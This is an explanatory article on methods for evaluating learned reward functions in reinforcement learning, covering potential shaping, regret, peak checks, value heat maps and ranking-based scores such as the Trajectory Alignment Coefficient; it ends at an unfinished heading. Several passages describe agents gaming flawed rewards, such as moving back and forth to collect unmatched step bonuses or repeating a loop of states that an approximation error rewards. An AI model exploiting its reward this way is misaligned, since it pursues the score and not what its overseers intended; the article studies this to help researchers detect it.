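# Methods for evaluating learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

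## What a learned reward is and what makes it good

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. The function that produces these numbers is called the reward function. It is easy to write for a board game, because the rules determine who has won. Nobody knows how to write one for folding a towel or helping in a kitchen, so researchers infer it from data about what people want: demonstrations, choices between two attempts, corrections, or recordings with a label for success. A learned reward is a function fitted to this data that gives a number to a situation, a single step or a whole attempt.

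People need to evaluate a learned reward function before relying on it, because training on a wrong one pushes behaviour towards the mistake. The natural standard is the true reward, which expresses what people really want. Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward in written form, which is why one has to be learned. Benchmark designers do have it, but subtracting one function from the other still gives a misleading answer, as even a very small task can show.

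### A point on a line

A simple example is a point mass on a line that must reach position 0 and stay there. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a task of this kind, in which the agent has a position and a velocity and chooses its acceleration. The version here leaves out velocity to simplify the arithmetic, and the mass can move up to 0.4 m either way in each step. Its position is the *state*, the move is the *action*, and a state, an action and the next state together make a *transition*. A sequence of transitions is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, possibly with some randomness. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins within 5 cm of the goal and 0 for every other step.

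The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9 and a mass starts at 1 m, moves to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and then stays put. If the reward is 0 for the first three steps and 1 per step from then on, the return is $0.9^3/(1-0.9) = 7.29$. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. Under the policy in this example, the value of the starting position is 7.29, and the value one step later is 8.1.

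### Where learned rewards come from

The usual method for learning a reward from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Many rewards meet this condition, so the method needs a further principle for choosing among them. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every behaviour equally good. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people do not always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

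Pairwise preferences ask less of people: someone watches two clips and picks the better one. To turn the choices into a function, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(G(\tau_2) - G(\tau_1))}$$

When two returns are equal, the predicted chance of either being chosen is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher return to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

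A correction can also supply preference pairs. When a person stops a robot and moves it differently, the corrected motion counts as better than the robot's planned motion, though not necessarily as the best possible. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, worked with 876 corrections from 120 people. They also built pairs from the moments before the person stepped in, hypothesising that the behaviour had been getting steadily worse, or had improved for a while and then got worse.

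Success labels are the simplest data for learning a reward. People mark finished attempts as successes or failures, a classifier learns to separate the two, and its output serves as the reward. The classifier's weakness is that it can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 robot reward models.

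### Reward, value and progress

Researchers use the word "reward" for functions that measure different things, especially in robotics. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that a single number per video frame may stand for progress, the likelihood of success, a value or a distance to the goal. Three of these look as follows for the mass on the line, where progress is the share of the initial distance that the mass has covered.

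| Position | True reward | Value if the mass heads for the goal | Value if the mass stands still | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 8.10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 m | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1 |

Every column is correct. The reward is flat except for a bump at the goal. The value slopes up towards the goal under only one of the two policies, because value depends on the policy as well as the location. Someone who expected the reward to slope smoothly towards the goal would reject the true reward.

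The functions also respond differently to a setback. Suppose something knocks the mass from the goal back to 0.6 m. The reward falls from 1 to 0, and progress falls from 1 to 0.4. The value falls from 10 to 8.1 if the policy will go straight back to the goal, but to 0 if the policy stands still. Because the size of the drop varies this much, Liang and colleagues, who test robot reward models on executions where something achieved is later undone, check only the direction in which a value moves after the loss.

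The name of a learned function does not reliably indicate which quantity it estimates, so that is the first thing to settle. Wang and Fitzgerald, for example, use the term "value function" for an approximation of the person's hidden reward, not for an expected return under any policy.

Converting a progress score into a reward also takes care. Suppose that an episode ends on completion and that the agent receives its progress score as reward at every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, staying at 0.9 progress forever is worth 9, while finishing at once is worth 1. *Event2Reward* (2026), a method that learns progress from robot videos, rewards changes in progress instead. It adds $\beta[\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t]$ to the environment's own reward, where $p_t$ is the predicted progress at time $t$ and $\beta$ sets the weight, so staying at 0.9 brings a small penalty at every step. The rule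 works only if predicted progress falls when the robot undoes something; otherwise the robot can earn a bonus for an action that set it back. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress score can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

The *Event2Reward* formula is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and any positive number $\lambda$, and build a new reward:

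$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The new function can differ from the old one on nearly every transition, and yet the best policies are the same. Rescaling is harmless because it multiplies every return by the same $\lambda$. Shaping is harmless because its terms cancel along a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

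The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once added and once subtracted, so these terms cancel. If the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't affect this term because the starting state is fixed before it acts.

On the line, let $\Phi(x) = -|x|$, so that states nearer the goal have a higher potential. The direct route 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0 earns shaping rewards of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.30, whose discounted sum is 1. The route 1, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0, which first moves away from the goal, earns −0.08, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.40, and the discounted sum is again 1. A mass that never moves from 1 receives 0.1 at every step, which also gives a discounted sum of 1. Shaping adds the same amount to the return of every behaviour, so their ranking doesn't change.

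For tasks with episodes that end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also requires the potential to be zero at terminal states, because otherwise an agent could gain by choosing where to stop. Similarly, adding the same constant to the reward at every step makes no difference in a task that never ends, but if the agent can end the episode, a positive constant gives it a reason to delay ending it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. For example, if an agent gets a bonus for each step towards the goal but no matching penalty for steps away from it, and the bonus is large enough, the best plan is to move back and forth repeatedly.

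If the potential $\Phi$ is the value function of the best policy, the shaped reward becomes the optimal advantage, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available. On the line, it is 0 for the move from 1 m to 0.6 m, −0.73 for standing still at 1 m, and 0 for staying at the goal. It has no peak at the goal, and an agent can act perfectly on it by looking one step ahead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that methods which learn from preferences often end up approximating this function, because people judge a clip by how good its decisions were as well as by what it achieved. The exact advantage is safe to use as a reward, but an approximation may not be, because if its errors give some loop of states a positive total reward, an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop.

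More data does not always settle which version of a reward is right. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each data source could reveal about a reward if the data were unlimited. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, provided the potential is equal across the starting states. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward on every possible transition, but only if people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which is a strong assumption. Two teams could therefore train on the same comparisons, arrive at different reward values and both be right.

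### Regret, and an error that stays hidden

A measure of quality that ignores harmless differences has to look at what the reward leads an agent to do. *Regret* does this. Write $\pi^*_R$ for the best policy under the true reward $R$, $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ for the best policy under the learned reward $\hat R$, and $G_R(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy. Then

$$\text{regret} = G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})$$

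A learned reward that differs from the true one only by scaling and shaping has zero regret. One that leads the mass along the detour above has a regret of 0.73, and one that parks it at 0.3 m has a regret of 7.29, the whole of what there was to gain. (Knox and colleagues also use the word for a single stretch of behaviour and how far it falls short of the best.)

Regret depends on the environment as well as on the reward. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case in which the next state is random whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same and even a bad learned reward has zero regret. Their more instructive example has three states, A, B and C, which the user prefers in that order. The learned reward correctly ranks A first but swaps B and C. An agent trained on it goes to A, so its regret is zero. If a change in the environment then makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C,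 the state the user likes least. With true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C, regret rises from 0 to 0.8 even though the learned reward hasn't changed.

Asking whether a reward is good therefore means asking several questions, and the swapped reward does well on some and badly on others. It correctly ranks A first but puts the other two outcomes in the wrong order. It still gets two of the three possible pairs right, which could pass for a decent score. With only three states, an agent can easily learn a good policy from it. On a long line, though, an agent might wander for hours before it first reached a 5 cm goal, and it would then fail even with the true reward, while a shaped version of the same reward would guide it from the first step. The swapped reward does not hold up in new conditions, and other learned rewards may not either. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a reward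 can depend on the state in which a step ends, even unlimited demonstrations from one environment can leave it practically unconstrained wherever another environment responds differently to the same actions.

The way to evaluate a learned reward function that takes the least work is to find where it is highest and compare those outcomes with the true goal. Comparing its rankings with people's, on pairs of trajectories or large collections of robot videos, also covers lower-scoring outcomes. In benchmarks with a known true reward, researchers can measure the distance between the two functions with a metric such as EPIC, which ignores differences in scaling and shaping. In the rollout method, researchers train a policy on the learned reward and judge the reward by what the policy does. They can then repeat the test on new tasks and in changed environments. Training takes much more compute than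 scoring fixed data, so it also matters how well the tests that don't require training predict its results.

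## Checking where the learned reward or value is highest

Comparing a function's highest point with the true goal, a peak check for short, needs no policy training and no human raters, only the function itself and a goal whose location somebody knows. For a task that fits on a map, the check has four steps:

1. Freeze the function so that its parameters stop changing.
2. Lay a grid over the states of interest and compute the function at every grid point.
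3. Find the highest point, along with any others that tie with it or come close.
4. Measure the distance from the highest point to the true goal, and compare it with the error that the task can tolerate.

On the line with its goal at 0, a grid from −1 m to 1 m in steps of 1 cm has 201 points. If a learned reward is highest at 3 cm, the error is 3 cm, which is harmless because the peak is still inside the 5 cm goal zone. The true reward reaches its maximum at eleven grid points, from −5 cm to 5 cm. A program that returned only the first of these would report a 5 cm error for a perfect reward, so it should list ties. Grid spacing also adds a small error, since on a two-dimensional map with 1 cm spacing the real peak can be up to 0.7 cm from the nearest grid point.

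### Peaks over states and peaks over goals

In robotics, a learned reward or value function often takes the goal as an extra input, so that one function can serve many goals. An evaluator can then fix the goal and vary the state to find where the function is highest for a robot with that goal, or fix a piece of recorded human behaviour and vary the goal to find which goal best explains that behaviour.

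A function can do well in the search over states and badly in the search over goals. For any goal g, −|x − g| is highest exactly at x = g. Suppose a person moves the mass from 0.6 m to 0.1 m, which suggests that they prefer 0.1 to 0.6. The Bradley–Terry model depends on the difference |0.6 − g| − |0.1 − g|, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 for every goal at or below 0.1 m. A goal at 0 therefore explains the correction no better than a goal at −1 m, and the peak over goals is a plateau more than a metre wide.

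A reward function can identify the right goal without being higher there than on the way to it. For example, suppose a function scores only how directly a robot arm is heading for a goal g on a table top. A few corrections can be enough to identify g, because their directions cross there. But the function is equally high at every point on the way, so an agent that maximised it would have no incentive to reach g.

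### When a grid is impossible

A grid with ten values per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and 10²⁴ points in 24 dimensions. In *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) used a simulated kitchen robot with a 24-dimensional state. They instead plotted the learned value against only two quantities, the angle of a microwave door and the distance from the robot's hand to the handle. For a maze in which the state includes velocity, they plotted the value over position alone. Slices like these are easy to read, but they don't show how the value varies along the other dimensions. For example, the value could peak at the goal for a robot at rest but be higher still for a robot passing some other point at full speed.

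Random sampling covers all the dimensions, but thinly. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computed a learned reward for 5,000 state–action pairs of a four-legged robot in a large maze, using the same goal for every pair, and found that the reward fell smoothly as travel time from the goal increased. Such samples can reveal broad peaks but are likely to miss narrow ones. If a false peak fills a fraction $p$ of the space, $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. With 5,000 samples, that probability is 0.7% for a peak filling a thousandth of the space and 61% for one filling a ten-thousandth. A peak that spans a tenth of the range in each of six dimensions fills only a millionth of the space, so 5,000 samples would miss it 99.5% of the time.

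A third option is gradient ascent. Calculating how a neural network's output changes with each input takes little compute, so a program can start from some state and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the score. (Gradient saliency maps use the same derivatives to show which inputs a reward responds to.) Each run ends at a nearby local maximum, so the search needs many starting points. It may also end at a meaningless input. For example, if the states are camera images, the highest-scoring input may be an image that no camera could produce.

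Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, dealt with this by searching for whole trajectories and adding a term for realism:

$$\max_\tau \; \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau} \hat R(s,a,s') + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under a model of the environment fitted to recorded experience, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. For images, the search ran in a compressed representation instead of over raw pixels. A user (simulated in the experiments) then labelled each step of the resulting behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral, and the labels were added to the training data. In this form of the check, a person judges whether the behaviour with the highest learned reward is what they wanted. It doesn't produce a distance, but it also works when the goal isn't a point on a map.

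The best $\lambda$ depended on the task. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when the search could only produce trajectories that were possible under the fitted model. In a navigation task where the training data never came near the danger, the search had to be free to produce trajectories unlike that data. A search for false peaks therefore has to balance plausible and surprising behaviour, and it can miss a fault if it favours either too strongly.

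### Goals inferred from 876 corrections

Wang and Fitzgerald searched over candidate goals, using corrections that people had made to a robot arm. The corrections come from a user study that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first reported, with 60 participants, in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, and later extended to 120. Each participant watched the arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it somewhere else at any time. The researchers planned the arm's motions so that, without correction, it would succeed in 25% or 75% of its attempts, depending on the group. In half of the planned failures the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes altogether. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths. Wang and Fitzgerald used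 the 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned motion.

Their value function takes a few features of the motion relative to a candidate goal, such as the remaining distance and how directly the arm is heading there. They trained it on four kinds of preference pair:

- *Trajectory* pairs rank the corrected motion, averaged over its length, above the rest of the motion that the robot had planned.
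- *Timestep* pairs divide both motions into 30 points and compare them point by point.
- *Decreasing* pairs assume a steady decline before the person stepped in.
- *Peak* pairs assume a rise first and then a decline.

Decreasing and peak pairs can link neighbouring moments only, or any two moments in the right order.

To infer the goal of a correction, the researchers laid a 1 cm grid over an area of 40 by 60 cm, which gives about 2,500 candidate goals. For each candidate they calculated how probable the preference pairs would be if that were the goal, and turned the scores into a probability distribution $p$ over the grid. They compared it with a target distribution $q$, a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 3 cm and its centre at the true goal, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

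$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_g q(g) \ln\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. A guess that gives every grid point equal probability would score about 2.8 for a goal well inside the grid. The first two columns of numbers below are Wang and Fitzgerald's averages on held-out corrections. The third gives the nonlinear scores converted to distances, as explained below the table.

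| Preference pairs | KL, linear function | KL, nonlinear function | Nonlinear KL as a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 1.704 | 0.703 | 3.6 cm |
| Timestep | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.1 cm |
| Peak, neighbours | 2.570 | 0.239 | 2.1 cm |
| Peak, all pairs | 2.884 | 0.500 | 3.0 cm |
| Decreasing, neighbours | 2.095 | 0.159 | 1.7 cm |
| Decreasing, all pairs | 2.043 | 0.216 | 2.0 cm |

The linear function is a weighted sum of the features, and the nonlinear one is a small neural network. The network did far better with every kind of pair. With peak pairs, the linear function was barely better or slightly worse than a flat guess. Comparing point by point also worked much better than comparing whole motions, probably because averaging over a whole motion blurs the part the person wanted to change.

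A KL divergence is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it. If $p$ were also a Gaussian with a spread of 3 cm, but with its centre a distance $d$ from the goal, the divergence would be $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and so

$$d = \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{KL}}$$

A score of 0.073 then corresponds to 1.1 cm and a score of 0.703 to 3.6 cm. These distances are illustrations, not measured errors, because $p$ need not have that shape. The same 0.073 could come from distributions with exactly the right centre and a spread of 3.7 cm, or from nineteen perfect estimates and one that missed by 5.1 cm. The flat guess would convert to 7.1 cm even though it has no peak. An evaluation meant to show how far off the peaks are should report those distances directly, including the largest.

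Evaluators should also report how much error the task allows. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) derived their target by simulating 100,000 block drops for each shape and recording which ones landed in the hole. The 3 cm Gaussian isn't based on which drops succeed, so a low divergence from it doesn't show that a block released at the inferred goal would fall in.

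### What the corrections test leaves open

The low scores are less surprising because Wang and Fitzgerald trained each function to reduce the divergence between $p$ and the Gaussian around the true goal, which is the quantity the test measures. The preference pairs determined how the function scored a goal, but the training target came from the true goals. The result therefore shows that the function generalises to new corrections, but not that preferences alone would have put the peak in the right place. A robot learning in someone's home would have no list of true goals to train on.

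The task may also have been easy. In the same data, Wang and colleagues found that people usually let go of the gripper very close to the intended hole, so the release point nearly reveals the goal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because decreasing pairs use only the motion before the correction and still reached 0.159.

Wang and Fitzgerald also tested whether the learned values could predict when a person would step in. They gave a recurrent neural network the last ten seconds of values, calculated for the true goal, and trained it to predict the time left until the correction. In the tuning runs with the best weighting of the training data, functions trained on decreasing pairs gave an average error of 0.94 seconds. Those trained on timestep pairs, which had been best for finding the goal, were among the worst at forecasting, with an average error of 1.18 seconds. A combined model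 with one function of each kind did about as well on each test as the better of the two.

The researchers then shuffled each history, so the forecaster received the same values in random order. Errors rose significantly for five of the six models, so those forecasts had relied on how the value changed over time as well as on its level. The exception was the timestep model, whose training pairs all come from after the person stepped in.

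They also repeated both tests with each participant's corrections used only for training, validation or testing, so the models were tested on new people. The preference-based models found goals about as well as before, and forecasting became significantly worse only for the timestep model. An adapted version of MILE, an earlier method, became less accurate at finding goals. This is good evidence that the functions hadn't merely fitted individual habits, but it doesn't show how well they would work on new layouts, because the holes were the same for everyone.

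Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on any of these functions, and they leave that to future work. Their tests show that a function can identify a goal from a correction, but not that a robot maximising it would reach the hole. That depends on which state the function rates highest and on its values at the states leading there.

### Value heat maps

Researchers mostly checked the peak by eye before anyone measured it. In *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) learned values from recordings of experts that didn't include the experts' actions. They assumed that each recording ended at the goal, gave the last frame a value of 1, and multiplied by the discount factor for every step back towards the start. They trained on mazes from 4×4 to 20×20 squares and drew heat maps of the learned values for unseen 25×25 mazes. The maps were bright at the goal and showed sensible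 values around it. Because the training values were highest at the goal by construction, the maps tested whether the network could recognise the goal in a larger maze, and visual inspection suggested that it could.

In 2022, Chang and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the recorded agents were often not heading for the goal. Their method estimates which action caused each transition, then learns the value of acting well rather than as the recorded agent did. One experiment used a simulated building with a near goal and a far one. In most recordings, the agent went to the far goal or took a poor route to the near one. The learned value map was high around both goals and highest at the near one, which was correct. A robot using this map scored 0.82 on a measure that combines success with path length, compared with 0.53 when the values reflected the recorded behaviour. The robot's performance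 agreed with the map, which would have been weaker evidence on its own.

The same paper shows how much a reader's expectations can affect their interpretation of a heat map. In the kitchen, Chang and colleagues expected the value to rise as the door opened and as the hand approached the handle. They saw the first pattern clearly, but only "some indication" of the second. A distance or a correlation would have measured how strong the second pattern was.

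### When a correct function fails the check

Potential shaping can move the peak anywhere. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a shaping term with potential Φ changes the long-run value of every action in a state, under the best policy, by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

On the line, the best achievable value is 7.29 at 1 m and 10 at the goal. If the potential is twice that value, the new values are −7.29 and −10, so the goal now has the lowest value on the map, but the best action in each state does not change.

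Mapping a shaped reward also requires assuming what the agent does, since the reward depends on the next state. With the potential −|x| and a mass that stands still, the reward at position x is 0.1|x|, plus 1 inside the goal zone. Beyond a little more than 10 m from the goal, standing still earns more than it does at the goal. On a line that long, this reward would fail the peak check even though its best policy is exactly right. A failed check is therefore a reason to run a test that ignores shaping before discarding the function, such as comparing the returns of whole trajectories from the same start.

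A goal that ends the episode causes a different false alarm. Suppose the mass receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal zone and the episode then ends. The value is 1 one move from the goal and 0.9 two moves away, but it drops to 0 at the goal, where the check looks for a peak, because no reward remains. The highest values lie anywhere up to 45 cm from the goal, and all of them are correct. In a three-state example by Chang and colleagues, both states from which the agent can finish in one move also have a value of 1. The learned value at the goal may be arbitrary, because many training methods never update the value of a state where the episode ends. Edwards and Isbell avoided the problem by assigning the final frame a value of 1. A peak check therefore requires knowing beforehand which convention the function follows at the goal.

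### When a wrong function passes

A learned function can be highest in the right place and still keep an agent from getting there. Suppose a learned value is 10 at the goal, 9 at 0.3 m from it, 6.9 at 0.6 m and 7.3 at 1 m, with nothing above 7.3 within one move of 1 m. This function passes the peak check, but a mass at 1 m that always moves to the highest-valued position within reach will stay there forever and earn no reward. The same numbers are less harmful as a reward, because an agent that plans ahead will pass through the lower values to reach the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still at 1 m gives a return of 73 and going to the goal gives 93.7. Edwards and Isbell warned that agents can get stuck this way when they directly maximise an imperfect value function, and also tried using theirs as a shaping potential.

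A function can be highest at the goal and still guide an agent badly. Negative straight-line distance to the goal peaks exactly there, but in a maze it can also increase toward dead ends. When Venugopal and colleagues shaped rewards with straight-line distance, their agents did worse than agents rewarded only for reaching the goal.

They also measured slope as the share of steps along an expert's path on which the value falls. For the four values above, it is one step in three. On five expert paths through a large maze, they added small random errors to correct values and found that this share was high even when the errors were tiny, and that the values were noisiest far from the goal. This can happen because the gain from each step shrinks with distance. If every step before the goal gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent ten steps away gains 0.91 in value by moving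 one step closer. A thousand steps away, the gain is about 0.00004 on a value of nearly −100, so an error of one part in a million can reverse it, even though the peak would still look correct on a heat map.

The reward that Venugopal and colleagues designed cut the share of falling steps by about a factor of ten at low error levels. Across 13 simulated tasks, it raised average success from 20.0% to 44.2% with the same learning algorithm. They measured the slope in only one of the mazes, so a link between fewer falling steps and higher success is plausible but not established. Contour plots also suggest such a link. In *Physics-informed Value Learner for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), methods with higher returns tended to have smoother maps that followed the walls of the maze. *Mollified Value Learning* (2026) shows a standard method whose contours do not line up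 with the goal.

The other way to pass wrongly is to have a higher peak outside the region that the check covers. Consider the learned reward

$$\hat R(x) = 1 - x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^4$$

On a grid from −1 m to 1 m, the learned function is highest at 0 and falls to 0.5 at the edges, so the check finds no error. But at 1.5 m, which a mass starting at 1 m can reach in two moves, the function is 1.28, and it keeps growing farther out. Researchers have deliberately built rewards with false peaks, such as Mirage and SecondPeak, to test distance measures, but learned functions also develop false peaks by accident. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a learned exploration reward that remains high outside the robot's normal workspace, and explains that keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour during training limits the damage.

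The kitchen robot shows what happens without such a limit. The slice that Chang and colleagues plotted correctly had high values where the door was open. Yet when they used the learned values to guide training, agents did poorly on the task. They attributed this to falsely high values in states that the data didn't cover. They then fitted a simple density model to the recorded hand positions and set the value to 0 for positions that were very unlikely under the model. After that, agents solved the task consistently.

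The search should therefore cover every state the agent could reach once training starts, which is usually more than the data cover. In the navigation task of Reddy and colleagues, the training agent started near the goal in one corner, and a trap lay towards the opposite corner. Reward models that learned only from visited states treated continuing past the goal towards the trap as good behaviour. Agents that started from the far corner and followed these rewards failed 75% of the time. Another method searched for high-scoring, low-scoring and unfamiliar states and had them labelled. It learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test set, and its agent never entered the trap.

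## Comparing the reward's rankings with human or expert rankings

A peak check tests only the attempts that a reward function scores highest. To test how it scores other attempts, an evaluator can ask people which attempt in each pair is better and count how often the reward function ranks the pair the same way. This doesn't require a written true reward function, and most versions don't require training a policy.

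### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The simplest measure uses preference pairs that were not in the training data. For each pair, the evaluator adds up the learned rewards along both trajectories and checks whether the preferred one has the higher return. Accuracy is the share of pairs where it does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer:

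$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat G(\tau_i^+) > \hat G(\tau_i^-)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[\hat G(\tau_i^+) = \hat G(\tau_i^-)]\right)$$

Here $\tau_i^+$ is the preferred trajectory of pair $i$, $\tau_i^-$ is the other one, $\hat G$ is the return under the learned reward, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A reward that gives every trajectory the same return scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average.

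Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are compared. The earlier reward, which correctly puts outcome A first but swaps B and C, has an accuracy of 67% if all three pairs are equally common, 100% if every pair includes A, and 0% if every pair compares B with C.

Robotics tests often use the easiest kind of pair, a success and a failure at the same task. *Event2Reward* used 46 successful and 93 failed recordings of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Its reward scored the success higher in 417 of 433 pairs, or 96.3%. Averaging over tasks instead of pairs gives 95.0%, with a 95% interval from 89.9% to 99.0%. The interval comes from resampling whole recordings, which is sensible because one badly scored recording can make several pairs wrong. But none of the pairs contains two failures, so a reward could score this well and still rank a worse failure above a near success.

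Test pairs should also resemble the outputs the reward will score in use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during policy training a reward scores only what the current policy produces, so accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs can be misleading. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) used one test set to compare language-model rewards trained on different datasets, and found that accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered those in the test set.

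Human disagreement limits the accuracy a reward can reach. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the racing game to compare pairs of trained drivers. The participants agreed with each other 78.54% of the time. Suppose each person independently picks the truly better driver with probability $q$. Two people then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.785 when $q$ is about 0.88. On this simple model, even a perfect reward would match only 88% of individual judgements, and a score of 95% would suggest the reward had learned one person's quirks.

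### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score that runs from −1 for a fully reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation, applied to the pairs that a person has compared:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

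$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Pairs tied in both are excluded. The person doesn't have to compare every possible pair.

Without ties, tau-b equals twice the accuracy minus 1, but ties can change this. Suppose four attempts start 1 m from the goal on the line. One reaches it and the others stop 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m away. A person ranks them by how close they came, while the reward is positive inside the 5 cm goal zone and zero elsewhere. The reward correctly orders the three pairs that include the successful attempt and ties the other three, so tau-b is $3/\sqrt{6 \times 3} = 0.71$. Accuracy with half marks for ties would be 75%, or 0.5 on the same scale, so tau-b penalizes a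 reward less for failing to distinguish between unsuccessful attempts. If the reward ties every pair and the person ties none, tau-b is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the two sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states, since shaping shifts a return only by the starting state's potential. Muslimani and colleagues proved that this condition is both sufficient and necessary, so if the two distributions differ, some potential reverses the order. On the line, the direct route is worth 7.29 from 1 m and 9 from 0.3 m. Shaping with $\Phi(x) = -3|x|$ changes these values to 10.29 and 9.9, so the longer trip now ranks higher. The condition applies only within each pair, so different pairs can start in different places.

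The proof assumes infinite trajectories, but real clips are finite. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return of a 200-step clip still includes 13% of the last state's potential, so a large enough potential could change the order of two clips with similar returns.

### A driving example with mixed outcomes

The coefficient can also compare rankings of probability distributions over trajectories, so it can detect penalties of the wrong size. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six pairs that the four options form, giving a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6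 = 0.67.

Changing the crash's value to −200 lowers the expected return of the mix to 9 − 20 = −11, below that of staying parked.

| Return for a crash | Return of the mix | Coefficient if the person prefers parking to the mix | Coefficient if the person prefers the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −200 | −11 | 1 | 0.67 |

A test with only the three pure outcomes would not distinguish the two rewards, because both rank safe driving first, parking second and crashing last. But an agent trained on the first reward would drive rather than park whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 6, while an agent trained on the second would do so only when it is below 1 in 21. The coefficient still doesn't show how large the penalty should be. Any crash return below −90 ranks the mix below parking and gives the same coefficient, so finding the right penalty requires comparisons with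 several different crash probabilities.

### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

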